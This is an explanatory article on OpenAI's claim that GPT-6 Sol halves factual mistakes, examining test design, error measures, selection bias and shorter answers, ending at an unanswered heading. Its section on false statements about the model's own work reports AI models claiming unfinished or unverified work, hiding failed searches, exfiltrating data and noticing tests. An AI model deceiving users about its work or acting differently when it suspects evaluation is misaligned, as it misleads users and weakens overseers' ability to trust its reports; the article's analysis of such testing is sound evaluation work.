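# OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor

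## What did OpenAI say about GPT-6 Sol's mistakes?

When OpenAI released the large language model GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, it said the model makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. OpenAI counted false statements of fact in its own test, built from real conversations in which users had flagged an error.

OpenAI made the comparison in the factuality part of its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, which covers professional work, coding, computer use and collaboration style separately. *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026) both use the phrase "about half as many mistakes as its predecessor", so the wording is almost certainly OpenAI's. Both also report, from the same sentence, that Sol approaches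 the reliability of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model, at a lower cost. OpenAI also said that Luna, when it does more computing before it answers, matches GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test at about a hundredth of the cost.

### Sol, Luna and Astra

The names date from the GPT-5.6 series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number gives a model's generation and the name gives its tier of capability and price. The three GPT-5.6 tiers were Sol, the flagship; Terra, the balanced model for everyday work; and Luna, the fast, cheap one. According to SiliconANGLE, Terra and Luna trade some output quality for lower cost.

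With GPT-6, OpenAI placed a new model, Astra, at the top of its range, and Sol became the middle option. Franzen (2026) writes in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Sol is for complex work that developers and office workers do repeatedly, such as reviewing code or analysing data. Luna is for high volumes of narrower jobs, such as summaries and simple questions, and Astra is for the hardest projects. OpenAI was therefore comparing a mid-priced model with one that it had described in June as its strongest yet, so the result is more notable than if it had compared two flagships.

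Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the $4 and $20 that OpenAI was then charging for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, and Astra costs $10 and $50.

The releases followed one another quickly in 2026:

- **26 June:** OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, a restriction that the US government had asked for.
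- **9 July:** This was the date that *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave for the general release. All three models then opened to users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as Android Authority reported.
- **6 August:** OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol inside ChatGPT.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, about a year after the first GPT-5 by the count in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*.
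- **22 September:** GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out.
- **29 September:** OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol.

GPT-6 Sol was the newest Sol for only a week, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). OpenAI still updated the older model, and on 7 October it published a system card for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A system card reports a developer's safety and reliability tests of a model. This one covers, among other topics, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, answers to health questions, hallucinations, and performance in cases that users had flagged.

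At launch, subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-6 Sol in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for work tasks. Developers could use it through OpenAI's API. Users on the Free and Go plans had access only to Luna, in the desktop app. Pogorelec noted that neither model was yet in Chat, so ordinary ChatGPT conversations did not use GPT-6 Sol.

The split between Chat and the other products also affects what "predecessor" means. In a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of 3 September, OpenAI explained that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol referred to the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in Chat was slightly different. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the August update to ChatGPT was meant to make answers shorter, more direct and more factually reliable. If OpenAI followed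 the same convention three weeks after the Astra announcement, which seems likely, its claim that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes is a comparison with the API version. The Chat version may have had a different error rate.

### What the sentence commits OpenAI to

Neither Pogorelec nor newsroomamerica.com gives an error rate for either model. "About half" is a rounded relative reduction, which could mean a fall from 20 mistakes in a hundred answers to 10, or from 2 to 1. The difference between those two cases matters more than the halving to a user deciding whether to check an answer.

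The evaluation was internal, meaning OpenAI built the test and reported its own models' results on it. Press accounts of the factuality result compare Sol only with OpenAI's own models. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI did compare Sol with Anthropic's Claude models, reporting that Sol outperformed Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, at 9% of the cost per task. The factuality result, as reported, supports a claim that Sol improved on its predecessor, but not a ranking of its accuracy against another company's model.

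"Approaching" Astra means GPT-6 Sol had not reached it. Together with the companion statement about Luna, the sentence gives a rough order on this one test. Astra makes the fewest mistakes, and GPT-6 Sol makes somewhat more. GPT-5.6 Sol makes about twice as many as GPT-6 Sol, and Luna at its higher settings is level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model computes before it answers. OpenAI's settings are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and it added max with GPT-5.6 to give Sol the most time to reason. More effort generally uses more tokens, so it costs more and takes longer. OpenAI named the setting for several of Sol's other results, such as xhigh on AutomationBench and max on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional work. The accounts of the factuality result don't give a setting for either GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Sol. Effort evidently changes the score on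 this test for at least one of the models, because Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol only at higher effort. A halving with both Sols at the same setting would therefore be a different finding from a halving between each model's best result. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI reported each model's highest score at any effort, and it may have done the same here.

Luna's tokens cost one fortieth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, for both input and output, so price per token explains only part of the figure of a hundredth for Luna's cost. Either Luna also used about 40% as many tokens per answer, or OpenAI used the higher prices it had announced for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which would explain some of the remaining difference. In either case, "cost" probably means the cost of producing an answer.

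OpenAI gave only a general reason for the drop in mistakes. It said that it had trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's and had carried over the advances behind Astra's performance, including those in factuality.

### How the press passed it on

Most of the headlines were about price. Pogorelec's headline in Help Net Security led with "50% lower API prices", and VentureBeat and newsroomamerica.com also put the 50% in their titles. Readers who remember that something about GPT-6 Sol had halved may well be thinking of the price. The statement about mistakes came further down, and some outlets kept more of its qualifications than others. In *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster*, written for the phone site Android Authority, Gangwar (2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to internal test data.

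| Part of OpenAI's statement | newsroomamerica.com | Pogorelec | Gangwar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About" half | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| OpenAI's own test | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Conversations that users had flagged | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Close to Astra's reliability | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Luna level with GPT-5.6 Sol at a hundredth of the cost | Kept | Kept | Replaced by a remark that Luna is much better at facts, mostly at higher effort |

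Gangwar's version has the advantage of naming the predecessor, which the other two leave the reader to work out. Leaving out "about" does little harm, but leaving out the test set does more, because "half as many mistakes" then sounds like a rate across everything people ask. OpenAI's figure comes from selected conversations in which a user had already complained of an error.

Shortening the statement further, to "GPT-6 Sol cuts mistakes in half", also obscures what "mistakes" means. The halving does not cover bugs in programs, wrong clicks in web forms or false reports that a task is finished, all of which most people would count as mistakes. OpenAI tested such things separately. For instance, it has an evaluation of misleading claims that a model makes about its coding work, and it chose some of the tasks in its alignment tests because they tend to elicit dishonesty.

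### Errors, hallucinations and abstentions

Even on factual questions, a model can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose a user asks when a town's library opened, and the right answer is 1923. A model that replies "1932" has made a factual error, because its answer contains a false statement. The reply is also a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. If the model replies "possibly 1932, but I am not sure", the date is still wrong, but the model is not presenting it as fact. If the model replies that it does not know, that is an abstention, which is neither a correct answer nor an error.

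Usage in the field is looser than this. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI described a "capability-hallucination" evaluation, which concerns a model's misleading claims about its own abilities. A model could do well on that evaluation and still get the library's date wrong. In the October system card, OpenAI put hallucinations and cases flagged by users under separate headings, so a figure for one can't stand in for the other.

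A model can make fewer mistakes by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. If an older model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, a successor that knows more might get 85 right and 15 wrong. Another successor might know no more but decline to answer half of the questions the old model missed, leaving 70 right, 15 wrong and 15 unanswered. Both successors halve the mistakes, but only the first gives more correct answers. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately for its own tests, so readers can tell the two cases apart. The accounts of OpenAI's factuality result give only the fall in mistakes, not how often GPT-6 Sol or its predecessor declined to answer.

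## Which errors did OpenAI measure, and how?

OpenAI counted false statements in new answers to old ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) contains the main description of the test, under the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". OpenAI published the card with Astra on 3 September and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the day those two models came out. OpenAI had already used the same heading in the GPT-5.6 system card, so the test probably predates the GPT-6 series.

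### From a user's complaint to a test case

OpenAI explains the test's design in three sentences. The table breaks the test into steps and lists what a reader still needs to know about each one.

| Step | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, in which users had flagged a factual error | Which models, and over what period |
| De-identification | That the conversations are de-identified | The method |
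| Selection | The aim of capturing cases especially prone to hallucination | The selection rule and the number of conversations |
| Input to the new model | Nothing directly | How much of the conversation the model receives, and whether it may search the web |
| Grading | Two yes-or-no measures | Who or what grades the answers, and how accurately |

De-identifying a conversation normally means removing names, contact details and anything else that could identify the user. This can affect a factuality test, because nobody can check an answer about a small firm once the firm's name is gone. OpenAI may have dropped such conversations or left them ungraded.

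The new model apparently answers the old request again. OpenAI doesn't say this outright, but one of its two measures is whether the model reproduces the error that the user flagged, which it can only do by writing a new answer. Most likely the model receives the conversation up to the faulty answer and replies from there. If it also received the user's complaint, the test would be much easier, because the complaint points out the error.

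Users sometimes flag a true statement as an error, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone checked the flagged errors before including them in the test. If a flag is mistaken, the test may count a model's correct statement as a repeated error.

Web access could change the result a great deal, because a model that can search may look up a date it would otherwise have to recall. The same questions could therefore test either how well a model uses sources or how much it has retained from training. In August, OpenAI attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement in ChatGPT to better use of the sources the model finds. The original conversations took place in ChatGPT, where search is often available, but the test may have run elsewhere. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through the API for the scores in the Astra announcement, and warned that the tools and system prompts there can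 differ from those in ChatGPT.

The grader was probably another language model. OpenAI often uses models to grade open-ended answers, and in the same announcement it says it used GPT-5.4 to grade answers on HealthBench Professional, a test of questions from clinicians. Any grader makes errors, and random ones would tend to make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose the true share of answers with an error falls from 20% to 10%, and the grader catches 90% of the faulty answers but also marks 5% of the error-free ones as faulty. The measured share would then fall from 22% to 13.5%, a drop of 39% instead of 50%.

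Grading errors would be more worrying if they differed between the two models. A grader that OpenAI trained on much the same data as GPT-6 Sol could have learned some of the same falsehoods and mark them as correct. This would exaggerate the improvement if GPT-6 Sol shares more of these falsehoods with the grader than its predecessor does. A comparison between the grader and human fact-checkers would show how much this matters, but OpenAI doesn't give one in the card.

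### What counts as a mistake

OpenAI records whether each new answer contains any factual error, and calls the resulting figure the response-level hallucination rate. It also records whether the answer repeats the specific error that the user had flagged.

Take the earlier example of the town library that opened in 1923. Suppose an older model said 1932, and the user flagged the date. The two measures would treat a new model's possible answers like this:

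| New answer | Any factual error? | Flagged error reproduced? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1923. | No | No |
| It opened in 1932. | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1928. | Yes | No |
| It opened in 1923, with money from Andrew Carnegie (who in fact gave nothing). | Yes | No |
| I don't know when it opened. | Presumably no | No |

The answer about Carnegie corrects the date the user complained about, but the any-error measure still counts it as a failure, just as it would if the answer had repeated 1932. The measure also doesn't account for the severity or number of errors, so an answer with a wrong middle name scores the same as one with a wrong drug dose or one with six false statements.

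OpenAI's "hallucination rate" in this test is the share of answers that contain at least one factual error, which this reference calls a response-level error rate. A claim-level error rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false. To calculate that, a grader has to split each answer into claims and check each one. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this here.

"About half as many mistakes" therefore most likely means about half as many answers with a mistake in them. That number can halve even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. For example, two models might each give ten answers, with ten claims in every answer. If the older model makes eight false claims spread over four answers, and its successor makes eight false claims in only two answers, the response-level error rate halves from 40% to 20%, while the claim-level error rate stays at 8%.

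OpenAI has used response-level counts elsewhere. In August, for example, it compared how often different models' answers to financial, medical and legal prompts contained "at least one factual error". Such counts are useful because users usually want to know whether they can rely on all of an answer. They are also simpler to apply, since graders don't have to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins.

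### Shorter answers have fewer places to go wrong

A response-level error rate depends on the length of the answers as well as their accuracy. If an answer contains *n* claims, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being false, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 20% for an answer with 11 claims.

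This matters for GPT-6 Sol because its answers are shorter than its predecessor's, at least on some tests. OpenAI reports that on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, the average answer shrank by about 45%, from 1,764 characters with GPT-5.6 Sol to 977 with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna's answers were about 35% shorter than GPT-5.6 Luna's. On HealthBench Professional, Sol's average fell by slightly more than half, from 3,228 characters to 1,573.

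The table uses invented rates to illustrate the possible effect of a 45% cut in length, assuming the number of claims falls by the same proportion.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claim-level error rate | Response-level error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 2% | 33% |
| Successor with answers of the same length and more accurate claims | 20 | 0.9% | 17% |
| Successor with shorter answers and equally accurate claims | 11 | 2% | 20% |
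| Successor with shorter answers and slightly more accurate claims | 11 | 1.6% | 16% |

In this example, the response-level error rate halves mostly because the answers are shorter and partly because they are slightly more accurate. If the answers had stayed the same length, the claim-level error rate would have had to fall by more than half to produce the same result.

It is unclear whether this happened in the flagged-conversation evaluation, because OpenAI gives no answer lengths for it. The health tests may not be typical, since Pogorelec reports from the launch announcement that the new models' answers in technical and coding conversations are only slightly shorter and keep their substance. OpenAI corrects its HealthBench scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to include something the graders are looking for. Counting answers with any error favours short answers instead,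 but OpenAI describes no correction for that bias.

A shorter answer with fewer errors can be better for the user, who has fewer false statements to catch, but shortening an answer doesn't make any given sentence more trustworthy. The figures for reproduced errors would help to separate the effect of brevity from that of greater accuracy, since cutting side details does little to stop a model from repeating a false answer to the main question. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol did better than its predecessor on these errors too, so brevity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though it could explain a good part of it.

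### The September results

OpenAI's system card shows the rates for both measures in charts. The text describes the rates but gives no percentage for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Luna or Astra at any reasoning effort.

| Model | Compared with | Answers with a factual error | Flagged errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors | Significantly less likely |
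| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors in the card; about half as many mistakes in the announcement | Less likely |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | Substantially fewer errors | Less likely |
| GPT-6 Luna at higher effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | About level, according to the announcement | Not stated |

In the card, OpenAI reports for Astra, and again for Sol and Luna, that the improvements were especially large at very low latency and reasoning settings, where the model answers quickly. So the gap between the generations varies by setting, and "about half" can't describe every setting equally well. If OpenAI took the figure from a low setting, someone who runs Sol at max should expect a smaller improvement. If it compared the two models' best results, errors at low effort may have fallen by more than half.

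A larger gain at low effort is plausible, although OpenAI doesn't explain it. With more computing time, an older model can check a date or reconsider a name before it answers, so it may catch some of its own errors. A fast answer depends more on what the model gets right the first time. A larger gain at low effort would also make the result more useful to people who choose that setting to save time or money.

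Without the sample size, it is hard to judge how precise "about half" is. Suppose the response-level error rate fell from 40% to 20% on 100 conversations. If the two models' results are independent, the 95% margin of error on that fall would be about 12 percentage points, so the true fall could be anywhere from 8 to 32 points. With 1,000 conversations, the margin would be about 4 points. Running both models on the same conversations would usually narrow these margins somewhat.

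OpenAI did publish margins of error for other tests in the same card. For example, GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the time on prompts designed to talk a model into giving high-risk biological help, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 88.9%. OpenAI gives no interval or test of statistical significance in its discussion of the factuality results. When it says Astra was "significantly" less likely to reproduce flagged errors, it may mean statistically significant or just "much".

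OpenAI warns readers not to treat the error rates it measured as production rates. It chose conversations that were especially likely to produce hallucinations, so it expects these rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use.

### False statements about the model's own work

The launch announcement also covers false statements that a model makes about what it has done. For example, a coding agent might report that all the tests pass when it never ran them, and the user may not find out until the program fails. OpenAI treats such statements as deception and reports them under alignment, its testing of whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

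In the coding-deception test, OpenAI gives a model programming tasks and examines the final message that it sends to the user. A misleading statement in that message counts as a failure. Examples include claims that the model:

- completed an action that it didn't complete
- had access to a tool that it didn't have
- verified work that it hadn't verified
- is still working in the background when it isn't.

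In the simpler broken-search-tool test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. For example, if a user asks for today's exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, a model that gives a figure without mentioning the failed search fails, even if the figure happens to be right. The model can pass while offering an outdated figure from memory, as long as it first explains that it couldn't search.

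The broken-search-tool test measures whether the user receives an honest account of where the answer came from. Unlike in a factuality test, a statement can therefore pass or fail whether or not it is true.

At maximum reasoning effort, the failure rates of the GPT-5.6 models were several times those of their successors:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna compared with GPT-6 Luna |
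|---|---|---|
| Coding deception | Nearly 8 times as high | More than 3 times as high |
| Broken search tool | Nearly 16 times as high | Nearly 3 times as high |

These ratios mean that Sol's failure rates fell by about 87% and 94%, far more than the halving of factual errors. Luna's fell by roughly two thirds on both tests. OpenAI again put the underlying rates in charts and only the ratios in the text.

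The ratios also don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra, because OpenAI slightly changed both tests before the Sol and Luna launch. In the original card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 4 times Astra's on coding deception and 10 times Astra's on the broken search tool. Those ratios suggest a smaller improvement than GPT-6 Sol's, but they come from the earlier versions of the tests. OpenAI reran Astra on the new versions and published those scores in the charts alongside Sol's and Luna's.

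Because OpenAI chose the coding-deception tasks to elicit dishonesty, it doesn't expect the rates to match how often the models mislead people in real use. OpenAI also ran both tests without its standard developer prompt, the background instructions it includes in its own products partly to prevent this behaviour. The results may therefore be more relevant to developers who build on the API with their own instructions than to people who use Codex or ChatGPT Work.

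OpenAI also looked at more ordinary work by simulating how GPT-6 Sol would have handled 50,319 tasks from Codex use inside the company. It then looked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity. It flagged behaviour at the two lowest severity levels in 14.80% of tasks for GPT-6 Sol, compared with 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags for deception, concealed uncertainty and ignoring instructions were among those that fell most, while flags for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data, increased. The overall fall is about a quarter, much less than the eightfold improvement on coding deception. The two results aren't directly comparable because the flags cover many kinds of behaviour besides false statements, but the simulation suggests that the difference between the models is smaller in everyday coding work than in the deliberately difficult tests.

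A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In the same simulation, GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 4.76% of tasks, up from 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or either Sol model had shown such signs, GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer flags for more serious behaviour than its predecessor, almost the same as the 36% across all tasks. The test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't account for the improvement in the simulation. OpenAI doesn't give a similar breakdown for Sol's coding-deception result, where the tasks are more artificial and might be easier to recognise as tests.

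In the Astra announcement, OpenAI also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2% and Astra 4.2%, where lower is better. This is almost certainly the capability-hallucination evaluation, because the ratio of almost 3 to 1 matches OpenAI's statement, in the same announcement, that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. The benchmark therefore doesn't supply the missing factual error rate, and halving 12.2% would not give GPT-6 Sol's.

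## Does half as many mistakes on flagged conversations mean half as many in ordinary use?

The flagged-conversation evaluation is good evidence that GPT-6 Sol makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the reduction in ordinary use could be well below half, or more than half. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in production, but doesn't say whether to expect the same halving there.

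### A halving can spare users many mistakes or few

Cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% removes 200 faulty answers in every 1,000, while cutting it from 2% to 1% removes 10. Someone who asks 200 questions a month would get about 40 faulty answers at a rate of 20% and about two at 1%.

OpenAI published absolute error rates for ordinary use when it launched GPT-5 in 2025. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the share of ChatGPT answers with at least one major factual error. It covers two versions of GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, and the faster gpt-5-main) and two older models, o3 and GPT-4o. The table lists those rates alongside the invented ones and a result from OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks.

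| Comparison | Old rate | New rate | Relative reduction | Fewer per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, error-prone questions | 40% | 20% | 50% | 200 |
| Invented, easy questions | 2% | 1% | 50% | 10 |
| o3 and gpt-5-thinking, answers with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% | 172 |
| GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, coding tasks flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour | 0.131% | 0.083% | 36% | 0.5 |

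The coding result concerns misaligned behaviour, not factual errors, but it shows that a large percentage drop can be a small absolute one. In 50,319 tasks, OpenAI counted 66 of the more serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. That is a 36% drop, but only about one fewer flag per 2,100 tasks.

Flagged conversations are much harder than ordinary ones. Even if GPT-6 Sol halved errors everywhere, it would therefore prevent far fewer errors per 1,000 answers in ordinary use than in the test.

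### How the choice of questions can favour the newer model

If a tester collects questions that an old model got wrong, a new model can do better on them without being more accurate overall, because its mistakes may fall on other questions. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time.

Suppose an old model errs 2% of the time on 90% of prompts and 50% of the time on the other 10%. Its overall error rate is

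0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

A tester now samples prompts on which the old model erred. About 73.5% of these come from the hard tenth, because that tenth accounts for 5 of the 6.8 percentage points. If the old model answers the sampled prompts again, its error rate is

0.735 × 50% + 0.265 × 2% ≈ 37%

The old model got every one of these prompts wrong the first time, so its error rate has dropped from 100% to 37% with no change in the model.

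Now suppose a new model is equally accurate overall, but the tenth of prompts that are hard for it is unrelated to the tenth that are hard for the old model. It errs on 6.8% of the sampled prompts, the same rate as on any others. It therefore appears to make 82% fewer mistakes than the old model, even though the two are equally reliable in ordinary use. If the same prompts are hard for both models, the new one also errs on 37% of the sample, and the apparent advantage disappears.

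Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since two models from one company are likely to share many weaknesses. In this example, the new model appears to make half as many mistakes as the old one if they share about 45% of their hard prompts. The table gives more cases, all for two models that are equally accurate overall.

| Whose errors supplied the prompts | Hard prompts in common | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate | Apparent change |
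|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's | Only by chance (10%) | 37% | 7% | 82% fewer |
| Old model's | 45% | 37% | 19% | Half as many |
| Old model's | All | 37% | 37% | None |
| An earlier, third model's | Old model shares 60% with it, new model 30% | 24% | 14% | 43% fewer |
| New model's | 45% | 19% | 37% | Twice as many |

OpenAI doesn't say which model produced the flagged errors. It refers only to "users of our prior models", which may include GPT-5.6 Sol. If it has used the same conversations since the GPT-5.6 system card, most or all of the errors must come from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol. That would weaken the bias but might not remove it, because GPT-5.6 Sol may resemble those older models more than GPT-6 Sol does. If OpenAI added conversations over the summer, some could contain GPT-5.6 Sol's own mistakes.

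OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect elsewhere in the same card. For one safety test, it used attacker models to write prompts that would get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8%. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score low because of how it made the prompts, and that these scores don't represent performance on real traffic. Much of the gap may still be real, since OpenAI trained the GPT-6 models to resist such attacks.

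A newer model doesn't always do better on difficult past cases, though. OpenAI also tests its models on safety conversations built around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and GPT-6 Sol performed about as well on these as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI could check for selection bias by reversing the test. It would collect conversations in which users flagged GPT-6 Sol's errors and run GPT-5.6 Sol on them. These prompts would put GPT-6 Sol at a disadvantage, so if it still made fewer errors, selection could not be the reason.

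### From hard questions to everyday ones

Suppose selection bias plays no part and GPT-6 Sol really does halve errors on the kind of question that users flag. The effect on everyday use then depends on how many everyday errors come from such questions. If the model is no better on other questions, the overall reduction is

share of everyday errors that come from flag-prone questions × 50%

In the invented example, the hard tenth of prompts produces about 74% of the old model's errors. Halving the error rate on those prompts, from 50% to 25%, would cut the overall rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, a fall of 37%. If only 1% of prompts were hard, they would account for about a fifth of the errors, and the overall fall would be 10%. Any improvement on the easier prompts would make the overall fall larger in both cases.

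The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use than on flagged conversations. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6 Sol's advantage was much smaller in the simulation of everyday coding than on the tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty.

The improvement might also be specific to the kinds of error that users report. If OpenAI trained the model on reported errors, the model may have improved more on similar errors than on others. OpenAI says that half the prompts in its jailbreak test came from an attacker it had kept out of training, and it built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training had finished. It doesn't mention any such separation between training and testing for the flagged conversations.

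The test conversations come from ChatGPT, but GPT-6 Sol wasn't available in ordinary Chat at launch. Changing a program in Codex or processing thousands of invoices through the API may give the model quite different opportunities to get a fact wrong.

Mistakes could fall by more than half for many users in everyday use if "about half" describes a high reasoning setting. GPT-6 Sol's gains were largest at very low settings, and OpenAI said of GPT-5.6 in August that the lowest reasoning settings cover the vast majority of usage. That pattern may not apply to customers who use GPT-6 Sol for long professional tasks, because they may choose higher settings than the average ChatGPT user.

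### Shorter answers in everyday use

Part of the improvement could come from shorter answers, and the size of that part will depend on what people ask. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 12 lowers the chance of at least one error from 18% to 11%.

Shorter answers would have only a small effect in technical and coding conversations, where Pogorelec reports that answers are only slightly shorter. Going from 20 claims to 18 would reduce the chance of an error from 18% to about 17%, so GPT-6 Sol's claims would need to be much more accurate to halve the rate. The same is true of questions with one-line answers, which can be shortened by almost nothing.

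Flagged conversations may overstate the benefit of brevity, because long answers are more likely to be flagged for mistakes. If GPT-6 Sol shortens long answers most, its error rate will fall further on the flagged set than in ordinary use, where more answers were already short.

The chart from GPT-5's launch shows how far different measures of error can diverge in real traffic. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, OpenAI recorded these changes:

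| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were false | 12.9% | 9.6% | 26% lower |
| Answers with at least one major false claim | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% lower |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 13% lower |

The share of answers with major errors fell by nearly half from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, but the share of individual claims that were wrong fell much less. gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per answer, so shorter answers probably explain some of the difference. Some of it may also arise because the figure for answers counts only major errors, while the figure for claims counts all errors.

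The calculation that assumes independent claims is only a rough guide, because false claims tend to come in groups. For example, a model that confuses two politicians with the same name may get the birthplace, party and dates all wrong. When errors cluster like this, cutting a few sentences does less to make an answer error-free.

Whether a shorter answer helps the user depends on what it leaves out. In an August example about the weather for a ride, OpenAI preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's answer partly because it kept only the details the rider needed. But on the health tests, GPT-6 Sol's shorter answers covered fewer of the details the graders were looking for. If the user has to ask again for eight missing claims, the two answers together contain 20 claims, and the chance of at least one error is back to 18%.

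### Errors that users and graders miss

Users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who relies on a wrong opening time finds out when they arrive and the place is closed, but someone who reads a wrong birth year for a minor composer may never find out. People often ask about subjects they don't know well, where errors are especially hard for them to spot. The flagged set is therefore likely to contain few conversations about such subjects.

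OpenAI's any-error measure partly makes up for this, because a grader can catch a false statement that the user missed. But a conversation enters the test only if a user noticed an error in the original answer, so subjects where nobody notices the mistakes may never be tested.

Suppose an old model makes 10 errors in every 100 answers, and users would notice three of them. With a new model, those three fall to 1.5 and the other seven fall to six. The total falls by 25%, to 7.5, but users who judge the model by the errors they notice would think errors had halved.

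Mistakes could also have fallen more in ordinary use than in flagged conversations. In August, OpenAI said that it had designed the updated GPT-5.6 Sol to make fewer mistakes when answers depend on dates, numbers, sources, rules or assumptions. A reader can often look up a date, but may not realise that an answer rests on a false assumption. If GPT-6 Sol improved mostly on false assumptions, users could benefit more than their complaints indicate.

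An automatic grader can miss the same plausible errors that users miss. Suppose 40% of the old model's answers contain an error and the grader catches 90% of them, giving a measured rate of 36%. Suppose the new model's true rate is 25%, but its errors are subtler and the grader catches only 72% of them, giving 18%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate has halved while the true rate has fallen by 38%. This example is hypothetical, because OpenAI gives no figures on its grader's accuracy.

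### Why test on flagged conversations at all?

Despite these problems, flagged conversations have advantages. They contain questions that people actually asked, with vague wording and missing context that exam-style tests usually don't have, and errors that mattered enough for someone to report. Checking whether a new model repeats a reported error is like keeping an old software bug as a test case, and it is useful whether or not the result predicts the overall error rate.

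The high error rate also makes a difference between two models much easier to detect. A tester needs about 80 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, but about 2,300 from each to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Checking every factual claim in thousands of long answers is slow and expensive, especially if people do it.

Grading errors also distort the comparison less when real errors are common. The grader in the earlier example catches 90% of faulty answers and wrongly marks 5% of the error-free ones. If the true rate falls from 40% to 20%, it reports a fall from 39% to 22%, which is not far from half. If the true rate falls from 2% to 1%, most of the answers it marks as faulty are fine, and it reports a fall from 6.7% to 5.9%, so a real halving in everyday use would look like an improvement of only 13%.

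A random sample of ordinary conversations would avoid the bias towards questions that earlier models got wrong. It would need many more answers and a more accurate grader, but OpenAI measured factuality on production traffic for GPT-5, so such a test is feasible. Users could then see how much the error rate fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, and how high it still is, at the reasoning settings people normally use.

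## Did independent tests of factual accuracy find the same improvement?
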